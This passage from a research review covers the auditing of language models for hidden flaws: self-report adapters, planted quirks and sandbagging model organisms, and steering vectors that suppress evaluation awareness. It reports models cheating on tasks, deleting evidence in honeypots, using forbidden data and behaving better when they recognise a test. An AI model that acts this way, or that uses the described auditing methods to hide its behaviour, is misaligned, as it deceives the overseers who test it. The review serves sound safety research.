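The adapter also reveals symptoms more readily than causes. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game. The model's replies described 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and two without it. They never mentioned trying to please a reward model, which was what the human teams had to find. The adapter also produces many false reports. With a version whose training had included sandbagging models, 33.0 per cent of replies from the two sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues'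 game described something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8 per cent of replies from AuditBench models, which did not sandbag.

Part of this result supports steering. In a smaller model, Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single vector added at one layer, and correct self-descriptions became 2.4 times as common. The vector seems to make the model more willing to describe whatever it has learned. It doesn't represent flattery or any other particular flaw, so an auditor can use it without first guessing what the flaw is.

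In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) improved on this kind of training by blending the weights of pairs of models to create extra examples. The rate of correct self-reports on AuditBench models rose by 4.7 percentage points. An investigator who has to pick out the correct reports might gain less, given the tool-to-agent gap.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

The planted flaws in all these tests may not resemble flaws that arise by accident. Developers don't normally train a model on 40,000 documents about its own hidden flaw. If planting a flaw leaves unusual traces in the activations, a tool could score well by detecting those traces and still miss a flaw that wasn't planted.

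Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an early draft, where they trained two of their three families of models only on data related to the secret. This biased the activations so strongly towards the secret that the tools for reading them found the secret word unrealistically well. When they retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related data, the tools lost much of their apparent advantage.

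Szablewski and colleagues gave two models, each with about a billion parameters, three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk with seven training methods and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often. This control matters because any tool will find a quirk more easily if the model shows it more often.

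The results still varied widely. Investigators using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average. When Szablewski and colleagues built the quirk into one stage of a model's original training, instead of adding it afterwards, the rate was 10.8 per cent. For models that had picked up a quirk by imitating another model's replies, it was 16.3 per cent. The ranking of training methods also changed from one quirk to another and sometimes between the two base models. Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy Cywiński and colleagues had used, was unreliable. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to find twice, made it easier to find twice, and made little difference four times.

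Steering varied in the same way. Szablewski and colleagues measured the average difference between the activations of the altered model and the original on ordinary text, then added it to the altered model's activations. An investigator then guessed the quirk from the steered replies. This method requires no hypothesis, but it requires a copy of the model without the flaw. The strongest results for the other tools also generally depended on comparing the model with such a copy. An auditor who suspects that a flaw developed gradually during normal training may not have one.

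These models were small and their quirks harmless, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models with dangerous flaws. Still, the study undermines any ranking of tools based on one way of planting flaws, because the ranking could change with the training method.

Planted flaws may not always be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained sandbagging into the models directly, so the models never had to reason about it in words. A model that decided to sandbag for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also be harder to catch if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

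Model organisms can also have unplanned flaws. Because of a mistake in AuditBench's training data, some models learned to invent the user's next message, and this appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues checked. An investigator who reported this real fault would have received no credit, because only finding the planted behaviour counts as a success.

Researchers could instead test tools on natural flaws, but they would need cases where they already know the answer. They could audit older models whose flaws were discovered after release, using only tools and information that don't reveal the flaw. Such cases are limited, and the best-known ones may appear in an AI investigator's training data. Planted flaws are therefore hard to avoid, which leaves the question of how to make the tests less dependent on any one kind of planted flaw.

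Szablewski and colleagues recommend training test models by several methods, including imitation of another model, and reporting how strongly each one shows its hidden behaviour. The AuditBench results suggest reporting the gain over chat alone separately for each type of model, because a single average made text completion look generally useful when nearly all its advantage came from document-trained models. Tests should also include models without hidden behaviour and count false positives, as Taylor and colleagues did. If researchers ran each tool with both a weak and a strong investigator, they could see whether a poor result comes from missing evidence or from an investigator that failed to use the evidence it had.

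## Steering against evaluation awareness

Auditors can find a flaw only if the model shows some sign of it during the audit. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, so a good result may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It is verbalised if the model mentions it, for example by writing "This appears to be a test" in its reasoning, and unverbalised if it shows only in the activations.

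*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task that it could complete by cheating. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the model cheated in 7 per cent of runs. The same sentence barely changed the cheating rate of the previous model, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative because peralice chose a wording that had seemed especially telling in earlier work.

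Auditors have the opposite task, because their model already suspects a test and they want to know what it would do if it didn't. They can make the test more realistic, or tell the model that the situation is real, which it may not believe. They can also look for a direction that represents evaluation awareness and subtract it. Unlike the honesty steering in AuditBench, this doesn't rely on the model to confess, because the auditors watch what it does.

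### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiments

The clearest example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report released with the model. The main test used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios in which a model can do something wrong and apparently get away with it. In one, the model has been sharing a company's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is due, but the model could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log.

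The researchers tried 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these had become more active on tests of misaligned behaviour during training. The researchers found the other six by less systematic means, such as looking at which features were active when the model said it was in a test. The remaining four vectors came from pairs of prompts. For example, one was the activation at the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario." minus the activation at the last token of "The following is a real scenario."

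They then subtracted one vector at a time, at every token. They set the strength by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effect that didn't seriously damage the text, and excluded garbled transcripts from the analysis.

| Test | Mentions of a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
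| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, but most either did not raise the rate of misaligned actions or raised it to between 1 and 5 per cent. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of tests by less and never led to a misaligned action.

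The sample is small, so eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent. The strongest of 14 vectors will also tend to look stronger than it is. The random features are a proper control only for the ten SAE features. The researchers did not standardise the lengths of the vectors from pairs of prompts, so some of these vectors may have disturbed the model more than the random features did.

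Steering had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved during training. On the honeypots, some vectors raised that version's rate of misaligned actions above the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11 per cent. The final version's rate always stayed below Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 avoids misaligned behaviour partly because it recognises tests, but that training also improved its behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising them.

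The researchers also steered the model during longer audits run by another model. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter and could access user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data out. After the researchers subtracted the "fake or suspicious content" feature, it used the data and stated that this violated the policy. In general, the steered model went along with harmful instructions and leading situations more often, but did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

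### Later system cards

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used only vectors from pairs of prompts, some of which came from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. As controls, it now used vectors made from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. This is a better control because Anthropic built both kinds of vector in the same way.

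Only the vector contrasting an AI "undergoing testing" with an AI having a conversation had much effect. When the researchers subtracted it, the model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system prompt. Its overall rate of misaligned behaviour rose above the normal rate for Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. In three other tests, on blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero whichever vector they subtracted, although in some cases the model mentioned tests much less.

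This would be reassuring if the steered model no longer recognised the tests. To check, the researchers applied an activation oracle to 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript. They counted a transcript as showing unverbalised awareness if the oracle's answer for any token suggested it. Steering substantially reduced the share of transcripts counted as aware but left it fairly high, so the model may have avoided blackmail because it still recognised the test. However, this measure makes high rates likely. If the oracle had an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly reporting awareness at each token, about 64 per cent of transcripts would count as aware even if none were.

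In April 2026, Anthropic reported similar results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This time the three vectors represented recognising a test, being sensitive to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Subtracting any of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The same vectors had a slightly larger but still modest effect on deception in Claude Opus 4.7.

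Models have since become more aware of being tested, or at least verbalise that awareness more often. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models, but that the awareness had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects".

By September, the emphasis had moved from changing activations to reading them. In the white-box analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator reviewed transcripts flagged by monitoring, using a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. In some transcripts, the descriptions indicated that the model believed the environment was fake and designed to test whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. Evaluation awareness therefore doesn't always make a model behave better. The transcripts were selected for concerning behaviour and mostly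 came from an early version of the model, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

The effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour remains hard to estimate from readings alone. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) discusses these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and says they give little or no indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Steering experiments are one way to find out, provided that the vector changes awareness and nothing else that matters.

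### The inference from steering to hidden behaviour

The reasoning behind these experiments can be set out as follows:

1. Subtracting the vector makes the model less aware of the test.
2. The model then misbehaves more.
3. Nothing else that the vector does to the model explains the increase.
4. So awareness had been suppressing the misbehaviour.
5. So the model would misbehave in a similar way outside tests.

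The experiments give direct evidence of the increase in misbehaviour. They also measure awareness, though mostly from what the model writes. The assumption that the vector does nothing else is harder to defend.

One rival explanation is that steering damages the model. In the honeypot about leaked techniques, the steered Sonnet 4.5 carried out its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that this lack of discussion is unusual in natural cases of misalignment. The vector might have pushed the model into taking every available action, or made it worse at reasoning. Either way, the model could have deleted the files without any hidden wish to do so.

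The random features are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that any strong disturbance causes misbehaviour. But random directions often have little effect on a model's later layers, so they may also do less damage than a meaningful vector of the same length. A more direct check is to measure whether the steered model can still perform ordinary tasks. Anthropic tested a steered Opus 4.6 on two sets of biology questions to find out whether the model had been hiding its knowledge, and found no significant change in performance. This is also evidence that steering didn't damage the model's ability to answer such questions. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and long agent tasks with no temptation to misbehave would be more similar to the honeypots.

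### Vectors that change behaviour directly

A vector can also leave the model's abilities intact but worsen its behaviour for reasons other than reduced evaluation awareness. If the vector were the average of a direction for evaluation awareness and a direction for ethical conduct, subtracting it would reduce both. The model would then talk less about tests and misbehave more, even if its awareness had never affected its conduct.

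Anthropic can't rule out this explanation, but thinks it less likely because the pairs of prompts for Sonnet 4.5 don't mention good or bad behaviour. This argument is weaker for the later vector, because its prompts do describe behaviour, contrasting agents who behave differently when observed with agents who don't. A pair of prompts can also differ in unintended ways. For example, a "fictional scenario" may evoke villains and moral dilemmas more readily than a "real scenario" does.

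Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested for such an overlap in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They ranked individual MLP neurons by the difference in their activity between sentences where the model's reasoning mentioned a test and sentences where it didn't. When they held the top 5,000 neurons at their average level from the sentences that didn't mention a test, the model almost stopped mentioning tests, while holding 5,000 random neurons had little effect.

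The model also refused fewer harmful requests, even on questions where it had never mentioned a test. Holding 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent, while holding random neurons lowered it to 54.5 per cent. The drop on these questions can't be explained by the model no longer mentioning a test.

Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention, but ablated the refusal direction from the change it made to a layer's output, so that the intervention no longer pushed directly against refusal.

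The protected version suppressed mentions of tests about as well as the original but restored roughly half of the lost refusals. By their estimate, the lost push towards refusal caused 48 to 57 per cent of the drop in refusals, and the missing mentions of a test caused at most 4 to 10 per cent. The remaining 39 to 47 per cent is an upper limit on the effect of unverbalised awareness, because other internal changes could have contributed to it.

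Half of the drop could be a side effect, but that depends on when these neurons push towards refusal. If they do so only when the model recognises a test, this push is how awareness leads to refusals, and an auditor would want to remove it. If they also respond to danger in a request, removing the push makes the model more compliant outside tests too. The experiment shows that the same neurons affect both awareness and refusal, but it doesn't show which of these accounts is right. It also covers only refusal in one model, so the share could be quite different for Claude or for actions such as deleting files.

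Auditors could distinguish the two accounts by applying the same steering in conversations that the model doesn't take for tests. Anthropic found unverbalised awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work by Mythos Preview. If subtracting the vector made a model more willing to help real users with harmful requests in such conversations, the vector would have to be affecting more than awareness.

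### Suspicion that is useful outside tests

Even steering with a vector that changes only evaluation awareness might give a misleading estimate of behaviour outside tests. Anthropic points out that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a situation is a test, in which case it would also consider this with real users.

In one audit of Mythos Preview, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused and wrote about nuclear proliferation, without mentioning a test. But a tool that translates activations into words produced descriptions such as "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". A real criminal might well send the same messages, and the model might well represent those as a test too. Subtracting that representation during the audit could then make the model more compliant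 than it would ever be in real use.

Sonnet 4.5's "fake or suspicious content" feature raises the same problem. Suppressing it may make the model less likely to spot a test, but also less likely to spot a fraudulent email. If misbehaviour then increased, that would be evidence that the feature helps keep the model safe, but not that the model behaves worse when nobody is testing it.

### Models with known behaviour

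The most direct check uses a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua and colleagues did this with a model organism that behaves differently in evaluation and deployment. According to Feng and colleagues, steering made the model behave more as it does in deployment, even though the prompt still contained a sign of evaluation. This supports the whole inference, including the step to behaviour outside tests. The experiments on Claude can't support that step, because nobody knows what Claude would do if it never suspected a test. However, a difference that researchers have planted may be easier to bring out than one that developed by accident.

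*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a less favourable result. The researchers trained a model to output a marker linked to evaluation, so they could observe changes in awareness without relying on the model's reasoning. Steering vectors changed how often the marker appeared, but prompts changed it more. A line saying that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker on every dataset. A line saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

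Auditors should therefore compare steering with simply telling the model that it isn't being tested. This denial doesn't disturb the activations directly, so it carries less risk of damage. But it may work less well on the most capable models, which could take an unprompted claim that "this is not a test" as a sign that it is one. Steering would then have an advantage that wouldn't appear in experiments on models that more readily believe the denial.

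### Evidence for the label

A vector for evaluation awareness must have a causal effect, because if subtracting it doesn't reduce the model's awareness of being tested, the steered test adds nothing to the ordinary one. But auditors can't choose between vectors by how much they increase misbehaviour. Adding a vector for obedience to harmful instructions would increase misbehaviour more than subtracting any awareness vector, but it wouldn't show whether the model had been behaving well because it was being tested.

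A drop in mentions of tests is weak evidence as well. All 14 vectors tried on Sonnet 4.5 reduced these mentions, and random features did too, though by less. A vector might also stop the model from writing about tests without stopping it from recognising them. A change in evaluation awareness doesn't establish what a vector represents either. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering an open model with features related to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming.

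Measuring feature activity in the unsteered model provides better evidence. If a feature represents awareness of being tested and that awareness improves behaviour, the feature should be more active when the model behaves well in a test. Anthropic checked this with 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four features that had grown during training distinguished good behaviour from bad better than chance, but only weakly. This suggests that the features play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour but explain little of why it misbehaves in some runs and not others.

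Independent measures of awareness should also agree. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a probe from prompts that described the situation as a test and prompts that didn't, then compared it with the tool that puts activations into words. The two were only weakly correlated, so at least one of them is a poor measure of awareness. Until such measures agree better, an auditor who finds that steering raises misbehaviour from 0 to 8 per cent has good reason to distrust the original 0, but not to report 8 per cent as the rate to expect in use. To estimate that rate, the auditor would need more realistic tests, which Anthropic also called for after the Sonnet 4.5 experiments.
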